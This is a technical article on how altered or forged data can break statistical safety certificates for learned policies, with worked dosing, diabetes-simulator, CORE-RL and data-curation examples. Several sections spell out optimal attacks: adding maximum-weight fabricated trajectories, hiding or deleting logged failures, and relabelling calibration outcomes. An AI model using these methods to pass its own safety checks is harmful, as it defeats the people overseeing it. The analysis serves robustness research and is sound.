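# Breakdown points of statistical safety certificates for learned policies

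## What a safety certificate is and how altered data can break it

A statistical safety certificate is a test that uses recorded data to check whether a learned policy is good enough to use. The policy may set insulin doses, drive a car or choose a chatbot's words. The test produces a deliberately low estimate of the policy's performance and approves the policy only if that estimate clears a required level. Whoever runs the test picks an error rate δ, often 5%, and if the data are clean, the chance of approving an unsafe policy is at most δ. Real logs contain faulty sensor readings and mistyped entries, and sometimes someone has a motive to forge a few records. The breakdown point of a certificate is the smallest number of altered records that can make it approve policies it should reject.

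*Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, 2015) developed tests of this kind for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the results of its own decisions. Researchers now call the wider family Seldonian algorithms. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), they are appealing because a user can state a tolerance directly, such as at most a 5% chance of harm, instead of tuning penalty terms by trial and error. The conformal methods that paper covers control the expected risk, whereas a Seldonian guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ for the deployed policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the same test to training language models. Its algorithm returns "No Solution Found" when the data cannot support approval, and this output counts as safe by convention.

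### Policies, records and importance weights

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. A trajectory is the full sequence of situations, actions and rewards in one run of a policy. The return of a trajectory is its total reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the value of a policy is its average return. A record is one trajectory together with its return.

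The behaviour policy is the policy that generated the logged data. The evaluation policy is the new policy being tested. It may never have been run, so its value has to be estimated from the behaviour policy's data.

Suppose a policy decides once per patient whether to give a low or a high dose of a drug. The behaviour policy mostly gives low doses, and the evaluation policy mostly gives high ones. For simplicity, let a low dose always return 0.2 and a high dose always return 0.5.

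| Action | Probability, behaviour policy | Probability, evaluation policy | Importance weight | Return | Weighted return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low dose | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| High dose | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

Averaging the raw returns in the log gives 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.26, which is the value of the old policy. To estimate the value of the new policy, the tester multiplies each return by an importance weight, which is the probability of the trajectory's actions under the evaluation policy divided by their probability under the behaviour policy. The average of these weighted returns is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 2.0 = 0.44, exactly the value of the new policy. High doses appear in only 20% of the records, but each has a weight of 4, which restores the 80% share they would have under the new policy.

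Thomas proves that the method is unbiased for trajectories of any fixed length, as long as the evaluation policy takes only actions that the behaviour policy sometimes takes. The weights average 1 (here 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 4), but individual weights can be far larger. A high-dose record with a perfect return of 1 would contribute 4 to the average. No record in this example can contribute more, so the ceiling b is 4. Over several decisions the ratios multiply, so ten decisions in a row, each with a ratio of 4, give a weight of about a million.

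### The safety test, step by step

The test first computes the weighted return of every record and averages them. It then subtracts a confidence width, an allowance for the luck of the draw. The simplest width comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities:

width = b × √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ), where n is the number of records.

The lower confidence bound is the average minus the width. On clean data, it exceeds the policy's true value with probability at most δ. Finally, the test approves the policy if the bound is at least the required level, which in the simplest case is the behaviour policy's own value.

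With δ = 0.05 and 100 records in the dosing example, the width is 0.49. The lower bound is about −0.05, so the test rejects the new policy even though it is much better than the old one. At around 740 records, the width is small enough for a typical log to pass. With 1,500 records, the width is 0.126, the bound is 0.314, and the policy passes comfortably. The certificate's power, the probability that it approves a safe policy, increases with the number of records.

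The guarantee assumes that every record came from the behaviour policy. Thomas builds this into the definition of the data set, where each trajectory is labelled with the policy that generated it and treated as a random draw from that policy. The importance weight depends entirely on this label. A high-dose record has a weight of 4 because high doses are rare under the behaviour policy, and a forged high-dose record gets the same weight even though no policy ever gave the dose. Thomas also assumes that the environment stays the same from one trajectory to the next, and gives two cases where it would not: a robot whose joints have worn since the data were collected, and bacteria that have become resistant to a drug. Such changes can break the guarantee even when every record is genuine, and a certificate that tolerates forged records does not protect against them.

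It is hard to say how often the premise fails in practice. In *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Ozisik and Thomas pointed to an intensive care application trained on data from doctors' handwritten notes, where a parsing error might swap a drug or a patient's name. They object to screening out false records because the tester does not know how the environment behaves, so a forged trajectory can look like a rare real one, and safety often depends on the rare real ones.

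### Adding, replacing and deleting records

Now suppose the high dose in the dosing example is harmful, with a return of 0.1, and nothing else changes. The behaviour policy then has an expected return of 0.18 and the evaluation policy 0.12, so the evaluation policy is unsafe by a margin of 0.06. A typical log of 1,500 records holds 1,200 low doses and 300 high ones. The weighted average is 0.12 and the lower bound is slightly below zero, so the test correctly does not certify the evaluation policy.

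An attacker who can replace records will swap low-dose records, which contribute 0.05 each, for forged high-dose records with a perfect return, which contribute 4 each. After 71 replacements, or 4.7% of the log, the lower bound exceeds 0.18 and the policy passes the test. An attacker who can only add records needs 75, because all the genuine records stay in the average. An attacker who can only delete records cannot make the policy pass in this example. The best deletion removes every low-dose record, which raises the average to 0.4 but leaves only 300 records. The width then grows to 0.283, so the lower bound is only 0.117.

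Replacement is generally the strongest of these powers because, as *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) points out, an adversary who can replace records can simulate one who adds or deletes them. Comparing results from different papers requires some care with the budgets. In *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021), a budget η allows an adversary to change or remove a fraction η of n records, but to add n × η/(1 − η), so that the added records make up a fraction η of the enlarged data set. Ozisik and Thomas let their attacker add records, and treat replacement as the same problem once the attacker has chosen which records to remove.

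The other distinction concerns what the adversary knows. Random corruption follows Peter Huber's 1964 model, in which each record has the same probability ε of being replaced by a draw from some other distribution, regardless of what it contained. With ε = 0.02 and 1,500 records, an average of 30 records are bad, and usually between 20 and 40. Under adaptive corruption, an adversary sees all the data and then chooses which k records to change, and how. Ozisik and Thomas's attacker knows everything that goes into the test, including both policies, the error rate and the formula for the bound. The oblivious adversary of *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) falls between these extremes, because it must commit to positions and values before seeing the sample. *Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity* (2026) ranks adversaries similarly, with one who only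 resamples records at the bottom.

In the dosing example, seeing the data barely helps an adversary forge an approval. Random replacement sometimes overwrites a record that was already high, but this raises the required share only from 4.7% to 4.8%, provided that the forged records are still the worst possible ones. Seeing the data helps much more with spoiling a deserved approval. In the version where the high dose is good and the test approves, an adaptive adversary needs to zero out only 41 high-dose records, or 2.7% of the log, because each contributes 2.0. Random replacement by zeros needs about 12%, since four in five of the replaced records are low-dose ones that barely affect the result.

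The general theory is just as mixed. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) proves this equivalence, but for procedures that first draw a random subsample from a larger data set. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* establishes sharp separations between the two adversaries when the task is to test a mean. A certificate's tolerance therefore has meaning only relative to a stated corruption model. Ozisik and Thomas defend the adaptive model by arguing that a test that withstands deliberate attack will also withstand accidents. That is right, but the reverse does not hold. A count derived from worst-case forgeries will also usually overstate the harm from garbled sensor readings.

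### When an estimator breaks and when a test breaks

Statisticians had a measure of this sort, the breakdown point of an estimator, long before anyone certified learned policies. Hampel introduced it in 1968, and Donoho and Huber gave the version for finite samples in 1983. *Breakdown and Groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) defines that version as the smallest fraction of the sample that someone must alter to move the estimate arbitrarily far from its original value. For a sample of n values, the breakdown point of the mean is 1/n, because changing a single value can move the mean any distance. The breakdown point of the median is about 1/2, because the median stays within the range of the unaltered values until half the sample is altered.

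Applied to a certificate, this definition can either overstate or understate robustness. Every weighted return in the dosing example lies between 0 and 4, so no forgery can push the average past 4. By this definition, the average never breaks down, even if the whole log is fake, yet 71 forged records were enough to certify a harmful policy. Davies and Gather recognize that an estimator can reach a breakdown point of 1 if it may use prior knowledge of the range of possible values. For unbounded data, the definition understates robustness because it gives every test built on a mean the same breakdown point of 1/n, whether the evidence is overwhelming or marginal. Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, call the classical notion "very pessimistic" for this reason and instead ask how many observations must change to move a statistic by a fixed amount.

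Davies and Gather argue that replacing infinity with some large number would make the definition of breakdown less simple. This is a reasonable objection for estimators, since nobody can say which large number is right. But a certificate's test already specifies the required level, so the only change that matters is one that moves the lower bound across that level.

The idea of counting how many records must be altered to flip a test's decision goes back at least to Ylvisaker's *Test Resistance* (1977), which defined a test's resistance to acceptance and its resistance to rejection. Zhang's *The sample breakdown points of tests* (1996) calculated these counts for several common tests. Ke and Avella Medina generalise them by defining a test's breakdown point, for a given data set, as the smallest fraction of records whose alteration reverses the decision, with separate versions for changing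 acceptance to rejection and rejection to acceptance.

The two directions have very different consequences, and the level and power breakdown functions that Xuming He, Douglas Simpson and Stephen Portnoy introduced in 1990 measure them separately. A certificate starts from the null hypothesis that the policy is unsafe, and approval means rejecting that hypothesis. The level breakdown function gives the fraction of contamination that can make an unsafe policy look safe, and the power breakdown function gives the fraction that can make a safe policy look unsafe. In *Robust Hypothesis Testing via Lq-Likelihood*, Qin and Priebe (2013) express the same idea through p-values, as the smallest contamination that drives the p-value to 0 and the smallest that drives it to 1. The two fractions can differ. In the dosing example with 1,500 records, an adaptive adversary had to replace 4.7% of the log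 to get the harmful policy approved, but only 2.7% to get the good one refused.

Both are functions, with a different value for each true state of affairs, because it takes less contamination to disguise a policy that is nearly safe than one that is dreadful. For a certificate based on an average, the level function is easy to write down. If the policy is worth v, the required level is r and forged records contribute b, then a contaminated fraction ε shifts the average to (1 − ε)v + εb, and this reaches r when

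ε = (r − v) / (b − v).

The harmful high-dose policy gives 0.06/3.88, or 1.5%. This is about a third of the 4.7% found for 1,500 records because the level function describes an unlimited sample, where the confidence width is zero. With 1,500 records, the forger has to overcome both the margin of 0.06 and the width of 0.126. At 150,000 records, the width is a tenth as large and the required fraction drops to 1.8%. Part of a small data set's tolerance therefore comes only from its size, and collecting more data from the same source removes that part. Tolerance in the power direction tends to increase with sample size instead. Ke and Avella Medina simulated tests on normally distributed samples of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 and found that the fraction needed to overturn a rejection grew with the strength of the effect and rose slightly with the sample size.

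### Validity breakdown, outright breakdown and power

The level function comes closest to what a user of a certificate wants to know, but it leaves out δ. A certificate limits the probability of approving an unsafe policy to at most δ, and altered data can break this limit well before such approval becomes likely. The *validity breakdown* is the smallest number of altered records needed to push the probability of approving some unsafe policy above δ. The *outright breakdown* is the smallest number needed to make approval of a given unsafe policy more likely than not.

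For the harmful high-dose policy, the outright breakdown under adaptive replacement is 71, as computed above. The validity breakdown is lower because it takes the worst case over all unsafe policies, including those that fall only slightly short of the required level. If the high dose returned just under 0.2, the evaluation policy would be very slightly worse than the behaviour policy. The number of high-dose records in the log varies by chance, and with 44 replacements more than 5% of possible logs would pass. The validity breakdown of this certificate is therefore at most 44. It is that high only because Hoeffding's width is much larger than these records require. A test that approved some barely unsafe policy exactly 5% of the time on clean data could lose its validity to a single forged record.

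*Three-group variance-ratio tests for heteroscedasticity in linear regression* (2026) shows the same gap in a different kind of test, which checks whether the noise in a regression has constant variance. A single observation can force the classical versions to reject. The outlier-resistant version has a level breakdown point of about 8% of the sample. It did not break down in simulations with 10% of the observations contaminated at random, because the outliers were spread over the three groups, but its rate of false rejections still rose to between 7% and 11%. Outliers concentrated in one place distorted the test well before the breakdown bound. A user who relied on the breakdown point alone would have missed both this distortion and the rise in false rejections.

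Neither count means much by itself. A certificate that never approves anything has no breakdown point, since no quantity of forged data can make it approve an unsafe policy. Ozisik and Thomas similarly describe an algorithm that always returns the old policy as "technically safe". Davies and Gather give the example of a constant estimator, which ignores the data and has a breakdown point of 1. In the dosing example, doubling the confidence width raises the outright breakdown for the harmful policy from 71 records to 119, but it also lowers the bound for the good policy from 0.314 to 0.187. That is below the required 0.26, so the certificate now refuses a policy worth 0.44. A comparison of how much corruption two certificates tolerate therefore has to include the power of both.

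### The diabetes simulation

A comparison also needs a common case, and Ozisik and Thomas provide one small enough to recompute by hand. They used a Python version of a type 1 diabetes simulator approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. Before a meal, an insulin pump calculates a dose from two adjustable settings. A policy here is a probability distribution over pairs of settings. Each record contains one pair drawn from the behaviour policy and the return that followed. The return falls as blood glucose moves away from its optimum. Each trajectory therefore involves a single choice, as in the dosing example, but the settings are continuous.

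Ozisik and Thomas ran each policy 10,000 times and estimated the behaviour policy's value at 0.218 and the evaluation policy's at 0.145. The behaviour policy's value is the required level, so the evaluation policy is unsafe. It falls short by 0.073, about a third of the required level. They used data sets of 1,500 records each, added forged records, and averaged the lower bound over 750 trials. They measured the damage with a quantity they call α-security. They name 0.05 and 0.01 as typical error rates; at 0.05, an unsafe policy may pass at most one time in twenty on clean data. To get this policy approved, an attacker has to raise the lower bound by 0.073 plus whatever the certificate subtracts for uncertainty. That subtraction, and how far one forged record can move the estimate, depend on how the certificate is built.

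## Certificates from counted failures

The simplest safety certificate does not use importance weights. The tester runs the evaluation policy n times, marks each run as a success or a failure, and computes an upper bound on the failure rate from the number of failures. The policy passes if the bound is no higher than a tolerated rate. This works only where it is acceptable for an untested policy to fail, usually in a simulator, and where success or failure adequately summarizes a run. The diabetes data are unsuitable because they come from the behaviour policy and contain graded returns.

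Here, a record is one run and its mark as a success or failure. An attacker who wants an unsafe policy approved will mark some of its failures as successes.

### The exact bound

The standard bound is the one that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. Suppose the policy fails with probability p in every run, independently of the other runs. The number of failures X then follows a binomial distribution. A tester who has counted x failures looks for the failure rate p at which x or fewer failures would have probability exactly δ:

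P(X ≤ x) = δ.

At any failure rate above p, so few failures would be even less likely. p is the upper bound, and the chance that it falls below the true rate is at most δ for any number of runs.

If no run fails, the equation becomes (1 − p)ⁿ = δ, so the bound is 1 − δ^(1/n). With 299 runs and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.997%, which certifies a failure rate below 1%. With 298 runs it is 1.0002%, so the certificate needs at least 299 runs.

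### Hiding one failure

A policy that fails in exactly 1% of runs is only just unsafe. In 299 runs it fails about three times on average, and the chance that it never fails is 0.99²⁹⁹, or 5.0%. An attacker who can hide one failure gets the policy approved whenever it fails at most once, which happens 20% of the time. If the attacker can hide two failures, the chance of wrong approval is 42%, and with three it is 65%.

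The validity breakdown of this certificate is therefore one record, and the outright breakdown for this policy is three records, or 1% of the log. The attacker has to hide every failure that occurs, which typically means hiding six for a policy that fails in 2% of runs and fifteen for one that fails in 5%.

Longer tests can permit some failures, but this does not raise the validity breakdown. Let X be the number of failures in the test, and let K be the largest number for which P(X ≤ K) is at most δ when the policy fails at exactly the tolerated rate. Suppose a certificate approves every log with up to K failures. If one failure is hidden, it also approves tests with K + 1 failures, so by the definition of K the chance of wrong approval exceeds δ, however many runs there were. The excess shrinks as the number of runs grows, from large at 299 runs to slight at 10,000.

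Deleting a failed run works almost as well as relabelling it. If a log has 300 runs and one failure, deleting the failure leaves 299 clean runs and the policy passes. This matters in practice because a tester may have innocent-looking reasons to discard a failed run as invalid. In the dosing example, by contrast, no deletion could get the harmful policy approved. Adding forged successes is far less efficient than deleting a failure, since a log of 299 runs with one failure needs 174 of them to pass.

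### Counting extra failures

A tester who believes that an attacker can hide at most k failures can repair the bound by adding k to the observed count before computing it. The true count is at most the observed count plus k, and the bound rises with the count, so the corrected bound is never lower than the bound from the untampered log. No smaller correction is enough, because if the attacker hides k failures, the true count equals the observed count plus k.

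A log without visible failures then passes only if P(X ≤ k) is at most 5% at a failure rate of 1%. For k = 1 the condition is

0.99ⁿ + n × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05,

and the smallest n that satisfies it is 473. The table gives the same calculation for other values of k. The last column shows the certificate's power for a good policy, one that fails once in 1,000 runs, if nobody tampers with the log and the tester accepts no visible failure.

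| Hidden failures tolerated (k) | Runs needed | Share of the log | Chance that the good policy passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 0% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 0.21% | 62% |
| 2 | 628 | 0.32% | 53% |
| 3 | 773 | 0.39% | 46% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 0.48% | 35% |

Tolerating each additional hidden failure takes 135 to 175 more runs in this range. Power also falls, since a longer test gives a good policy more chances to fail once. The tester can recover power by accepting some visible failures, but visible and hidden failures count toward the same allowance, which is two for 628 runs. If the tester accepts two visible failures and tolerates no hidden ones, the good policy passes 97% of the time. Accepting one and tolerating one lowers this to 87%, and accepting none and tolerating two hidden by the attacker lowers it to 53%.

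The share of the log that can be altered without invalidating the certificate rises with the number of runs, but it always stays below the failure rate the certificate allows. At 1,500 runs, the certificate withstands eight hidden failures, or 0.53% of the log. An attacker who can alter 1% of the log can hide about as many failures as a policy with a 1% failure rate produces, so the attacker can hide all of them about half the time, however many runs are logged.

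### Random corruption is almost harmless here

The repair is conservative because it assumes the attacker can find the failures. Under random corruption at rate ε, most of the overwritten records were successes anyway. Cho, Luo and Gao (2025) analyze this case for pass/fail data in *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion*. A record is genuine with probability 1 − ε, and a genuine record shows a failure with probability p. Even if every overwritten record shows a success, a record still shows a failure with probability (1 − ε)p. The tester can therefore compute the ordinary bound and divide it by 1 − ε.

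Suppose 1,000 runs show no failure and the corruption rate is 1%. The ordinary bound is 0.299%, and dividing it by 0.99 gives 0.302%. An adaptive attacker with the same budget can hide ten failures. The tester must then use the bound for ten failures in 1,000 runs, which is about 1.7%, more than five times as high.

Unlike in the dosing example, seeing the data helps an attacker a great deal here, because only the failures are worth changing and they are rare. To make a 2% failure rate look like 1% in a very long log, an attacker must overwrite half the entries if they are chosen at random, but only 1% of them if the attacker can pick out the failures.

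The tester needs only an upper limit on ε to use this bound. If the tester knows only that fewer than half the records are corrupt, the bound for 1,000 clean-looking runs doubles to 0.60%. Cho and colleagues give a rougher formula for the same situation, 4 ln(2/δ)/n, which comes to about 1.5%. Not knowing the corrupted fraction is mainly a problem when the log contains failures, since some of them may be spurious.

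Random corruption reduces power much more. If coin flips replace 1% of the records, about 0.5% of all runs will show a false failure, and a policy that never fails will pass the 299-run test only 22% of the time.

Real logging errors may fit neither model. A crash that destroys a robot may also destroy the log of that run, so failures go missing more often than successes. If each failure has a probability q of being lost or marked as a success, the tester must divide the bound by 1 − q. For 1,000 runs without a visible failure, the bound becomes 0.60% if q is 0.5 and 3.0% if q is 0.9. The share of altered records would be small in both cases, so a low overall error rate in a log is little reassurance. A tester learns more by causing some failures on purpose and checking how many of them reach the log.

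### CORE-RL: 10,000 episodes per test

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) applies this certificate to policies bought from a vendor. It assumes that the buyer cannot inspect the policy, only send it observations and receive actions. The paper tests policies for three simulated robot tasks, running 10,000 episodes for each policy at each setting of sensor and actuator noise. A policy passes if the upper bound on its failure rate is at most 5%.

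The overall confidence is 90%, which leaves a 10% error rate to divide among the settings in a group, usually nine, so each test has an error rate of about 1.1%. If the true failure rate is 5%, the probability of 450 or fewer failures in 10,000 episodes is 1.07%, and the probability of 451 or fewer is 1.21%. A policy can therefore have at most 450 failures and still pass. The published failure rates have four decimal places, so readers can calculate the exact number of failures in each test and how many outcomes would have to be relabelled to reverse the decision.

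| Task and training method | Noise | Failures | Decision | Relabelled outcomes needed to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyCar, TRPO-Lagrangian | Uniform, on actions | 451 | Fail | 1 |
| SafetyCar, TRPO-Lagrangian | Adversarial, on actions | 449 | Pass | 2 |
| SafetyCar, TRPO-Lagrangian | None | 460 | Fail | 10 |
| SafetyPointGoal, TRPO-Lagrangian | None | 287 | Pass | 164 |
| SafetyAnt, TRPO-Lagrangian | None | 81 | Pass | 370 |
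| SafetyCar, PPO-Lagrangian | None | 1,369 | Fail | 919 |

(Both training methods penalize a policy for exceeding a safety budget. The uniform and adversarial rows use the strongest action noise tested, with no noise on the sensors.)

The decisions that one or two outcomes can reverse were already nearly as likely to go one way as the other. The SafetyCar policy without noise had 460, 459 and 481 failures in three batches of 10,000 episodes each. It failed the test without noise and passed it in some of the noisier settings. At this sample size, one hidden failure raises the chance of approving a policy with a 5% failure rate from 1.07% to 1.21%, and ten raise it to 3.4%. Wrong approval becomes more likely than not only after 50 hidden failures, or 0.5% of the log.

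GS and colleagues assume that the outcomes are independent and identically distributed, and they reset the simulator to a fresh random state before each episode to ensure this. They make no allowance for mislabeled outcomes. The adversarial noise in their tests disturbs what the policy observes or does, but the simulator still scores the resulting episode correctly. Leaving out labeling errors is reasonable when the buyer runs the simulator and applies the failure criterion, but would be much less so if the vendor supplied the outcomes.

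A policy can avoid showing safety violations without any tampering by ending every episode immediately. An episode therefore counts as a failure if the policy either misses its task or exceeds the safety budget. For the SafetyCar policy, this definition makes far more difference than ten relabelled outcomes. Counting only safety violations gives 300 failures and a pass, while the combined definition gives 460 and a fail. Halving the safety budget from 100 to 50 also raises the average upper bound from 5.2% to 22% across the adversarial settings for this policy.

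The paper also lists the episodes required for a 5% certificate at 90% confidence, by number of observed failures: 45 for none, 77 for one, 105 for two, 132 for three, 184 for five and 2,275 for 100. A log that shows no failures needs the same number of episodes to tolerate that many hidden ones. The tolerated share of hidden failures rises from 1.3% at 77 episodes to 4.4% at 2,275, approaching the 5% limit.

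GS and colleagues suggest saving effort by starting with few episodes and adding more only while certification still looks feasible. This breaks the guarantee unless the tester corrects for the repeated attempts. For example, if the tester passes a policy that has no failures in 45 episodes, and otherwise continues to 77 episodes and allows one failure in total, a policy with a 5% failure rate passes 14.5% of the time instead of at most 10%, even though no one has altered a record.

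Counting failures also limits the influence of any single record, because relabelling one outcome changes the observed failure rate by 1/10,000. CORE-RL also certifies average reward, using Hoeffding's inequality, and the published widths imply that an episode's reward could vary by up to 20,000. A single forged episode could therefore move the average by as much as 2, compared with an average reward of 21.7 for the SafetyPointGoal policy. The certified lower bound for that policy was −278, so the reward certificate was of no practical use even with clean data.

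### Certified Safety Curation: 200 labels

Counting can also certify the data a policy learns from. The procedure in *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) starts with a pool of logged trajectories, some of which exceeded a cost budget. It uses a learned score to rank the trajectories by apparent safety, selects those above a threshold, and trains a new policy to imitate them. To choose the threshold, it draws 200 trajectories at random and obtains a label for whether each exceeded the budget. It certifies that at most 25% of the selected trajectories are unsafe, with an error rate of 10%.

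The 200 trajectories are sampled without replacement from a finite pool, so the exact test uses the hypergeometric distribution instead of the binomial. The procedure first tests the 15% of trajectories with the highest scores. If this selection fails the test, the procedure certifies nothing. Only about 30 of the 200 labels fall in this selection, so whether the procedure issues any certificate depends on those 30.

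With 30 labels, the selection passes if at most four are unsafe, so relabelling one unsafe trajectory as safe reverses a refusal based on five. In a large pool, a selection right at the 25% limit passes about 10% of the time with honest labels. That rises to about 20% if an attacker hides one unsafe label, 35% with two and 51% with three. Three labels are 1.5% of the 200. The purest selection listed for PointGoal2, a navigation task, is 26% unsafe. A selection like that would typically have eight unsafe labels among the 30, so an attacker would have to hide four for it to pass.

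The same repair works here, but the test has little statistical power to lose. The purest selection listed for another navigation task, PointGoal1, was 12% unsafe. With 30 labels, such a selection passes about 70% of the time, close to the 65% that Haroon and Fleming measured for the whole procedure on that task. Allowing for one hidden label would lower the pass rate from 70% to 49%, and allowing for two would lower it to 27%. Even without this allowance, the procedure certified only four of the fifteen main tasks at the 25% limit.

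In these experiments the benchmark's own cost function supplied the 200 calibration labels, so they were correct by construction. Haroon and Fleming did flip up to 30% of the comparisons from which the score is learned, and the rate of false certificates never exceeded the permitted 10%. They attribute this to "the clean calibration sample", meaning the 200 labels. The result shows that a bad score does not invalidate the certificate, but it gives no evidence about errors in the 200 labels, where a few errors are enough to invalidate it.

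The certificate also covers only the training data. On the Swimmer task, the selection was 14.5% unsafe, well within the limit, yet the policy trained on it had an average cost of 59 against a budget of 20. Haroon and Fleming therefore also ran the finished policies and computed Clopper–Pearson bounds on how often the policies exceeded the budget, using 100 episodes from each of five training runs. For the Ant task the bound was 0.5%, which corresponds to no failure in 500 episodes at 90% confidence. If one failure had gone uncounted, the correct bound would be 0.8%. Because the episodes are pooled, the bound applies to a policy picked at random from the five training runs, and any one of them could fail more often.

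## Importance sampling with Hoeffding's bound

Where running the untested policy would be too dangerous, the tester has to weight the behaviour policy's records instead. The certificate that Ozisik and Thomas attacked is the one from the dosing example:

lower bound = average − b × √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

Returns never exceed 1, so the ceiling b is the largest importance weight that any trajectory can have.

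### The strongest attack

The attacker adds k fabricated trajectories to the log to get an unsafe policy approved. Ozisik and Thomas do not consider attackers who want a good policy rejected, since rejecting a policy does not put a bad one into use. The lower bound increases with each trajectory's weight and return, so the attacker's best strategy is to add k copies of a trajectory with the largest possible weight and a return of 1.

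For a task with many steps, the largest weight comes from taking the situation and action with the highest ratio of probabilities under the two policies and, if that ratio is above 1, repeating the pair for the whole length of the trajectory. The environment may be unable to produce such a trajectory, but the attacker only has to write it into the log.

A single decision can also have a large weight. In the diabetes simulation, the two pump settings, CR and CF, come from triangular distributions. CR ranges from 5 to 50 and CF from 1 to 31, and the policies differ only in where the distributions peak. If the behaviour policy's CR peaks at 45 and the evaluation policy's at 6, the evaluation policy's density between 5 and 6 is (45 − 5)/(6 − 5) = 40 times the behaviour policy's. If the CF peaks are at 29 and 2, the ratio between 1 and 2 is 28, and a record with both settings in these ranges has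 a weight of 1,120. Both ratios are constant over these ranges, so the attacker can vary the forged settings without reducing the weight, and a search for duplicate records would not find them.

### α-security

Ozisik and Thomas measure the damage as follows. Let φ be the safety test, π_e the evaluation policy, π_b the behaviour policy and J(π_b) the behaviour policy's value. An attack function m turns a log D into a log m(D, k) with k extra trajectories. The test is *secure with constant α* for π_e, π_b, k and a log D of n records collected from π_b if and only if, for every attack function m,

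Pr( φ(π_e, m(D, k), J(π_b) + α) = True ) < δ.

The definition assumes that π_e is worse than π_b, that π_e takes only actions π_b sometimes takes, and that the test keeps to its error rate on clean data. The test is secure with a given α if, once the tester raises the required level by α, no attack with k records can get the unsafe policy approved with probability δ or more. A smaller α means a more robust test. If the test is secure with α = 0, its guarantee holds under attack without any adjustment.

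Every test is secure with an infinite α, so the interesting quantity is the smallest α that works. It depends on how the genuine trajectories are distributed, which nobody knows. They therefore compute an upper limit by letting the genuine part of the log contain any trajectories at all. For importance sampling with Hoeffding's bound, the limit is

α′ = b × ( √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ) − √( ln(1/δ) / (2(n + k)) ) + k/(n + k) ).

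The last term is the forged share of the log, and multiplying it by b gives the rise in the average when the genuine records contribute nothing. The two square roots account for the width shrinking slightly as the log gets longer. With 1,500 records and δ = 0.05, one forged record gives α′ = 0.00068b, and 49 forged records give α′ = 0.032b.

α′ describes how far the lower bound can move, and a large move does not necessarily lead to approval. With a ceiling of 1,000, one forged record can raise the bound by 0.68, which is most of the range in which policy values lie. But Hoeffding's width is then 31.6, so the bound only rises from about −31.5 to −30.8. Ozisik and Thomas acknowledge that robustness also depends on the margin and on the accuracy of the bound on clean data. They suggest using α′ to choose between evaluation policies, with a preference for the lower value.

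### 49 forged records in both simulations

They tested the attack on the diabetes simulator and on a 3 × 3 grid-world. The grid-world policy has to move from the top-left corner to the bottom-right, and it earns a reward of 1 that shrinks with every step. Both tests used the same procedure, with 1,500 genuine records in each log.

| Simulation | Behaviour policy's value | Evaluation policy's value | Margin | Forged records at failure |
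|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid-world | 0.797 | 0.728 | 0.069 | 49 |
| Diabetes | 0.218 | 0.145 | 0.073 | 49 |

In both simulations, the unsafe policy passed in about 0% of trials with fewer than 49 forged records and in about 100% of trials with 49 or more. Those 49 records make up 3.2% of the enlarged log.

The two tasks have little in common, so the identical count needs an explanation. It is easiest to derive for an attacker who replaces k records that contributed almost nothing. The average then rises by kb/n. In a typical log, the unsafe policy's lower bound starts below the required level by the margin plus the width, so the attacker needs

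kb/n ≥ margin + b × √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

Multiplying by n/b gives the approximate outright breakdown:

k ≈ n × margin / b + √( n × ln(1/δ) / 2 ).

For the harmful policy in the dosing example, this gives 22.5 + 47.4, or about 70 records, where the exact count was 71.

The square-root term does not depend on the ceiling b, because a larger ceiling widens the confidence interval and strengthens each forged record in the same proportion. The ceiling affects only the margin term, which becomes negligible when b is large. With b = 1,000, the attacker needs 0.11 of a record to make up the margin in the diabetes simulation and 0.10 in the grid-world. The square-root term is 47.4 records in both experiments because it depends only on n and δ, which were the same.

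When the ceiling is huge, an attacker who adds k forged records to a log of n succeeds once k² ≥ (n + k) × ln(1/δ)/2. The attack fails with 48 forged records, where the left side is 2,304 and the right side is 2,319, and succeeds with 49, where they are 2,401 and 2,320. The minimum is 49 for any ceiling above 145 in the diabetes simulation and above 171 in the grid-world. Both ceilings must be above 1,000, because the published plots show average lower bounds of around 100 in one simulation and 3 × 10²⁹ in the other.

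The validity breakdown is only slightly lower. For example, with a ceiling of 1,000, a policy whose weighted return is 740 in one record out of 3,400 on average and zero otherwise has a value just under 0.218, so it is unsafe. About 7% of logs with 1,500 records contain at least two of the large returns, and in those logs 47 forged records are enough to get the policy approved.

### The tolerance comes from the width

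A tolerance of 49 records would be reassuring if the certificate could also approve good policies. The next table varies only the ceiling, with the same diabetes values and 1,500 records. The last column gives the value a policy needs for a typical clean log to pass, which is the required 0.218 plus the width.

| Ceiling b | Width | Forged records needed | Policy value needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
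| 2 | 0.063 | 117 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.126 | 81 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.316 | 61 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 3.16 | 50 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 49 | 31.8 |

No policy can be worth more than 1, so in the last two rows a typical log cannot pass, whatever the policy is. Weighted returns are never negative and have an expected value of at most 1, so by Markov's inequality their average in a log can reach 31.8 in at most about 3% of logs. Even a perfect policy would therefore almost always fail this test. The 49 forged records mostly serve to overcome an allowance for uncertainty that genuine records would almost never overcome.

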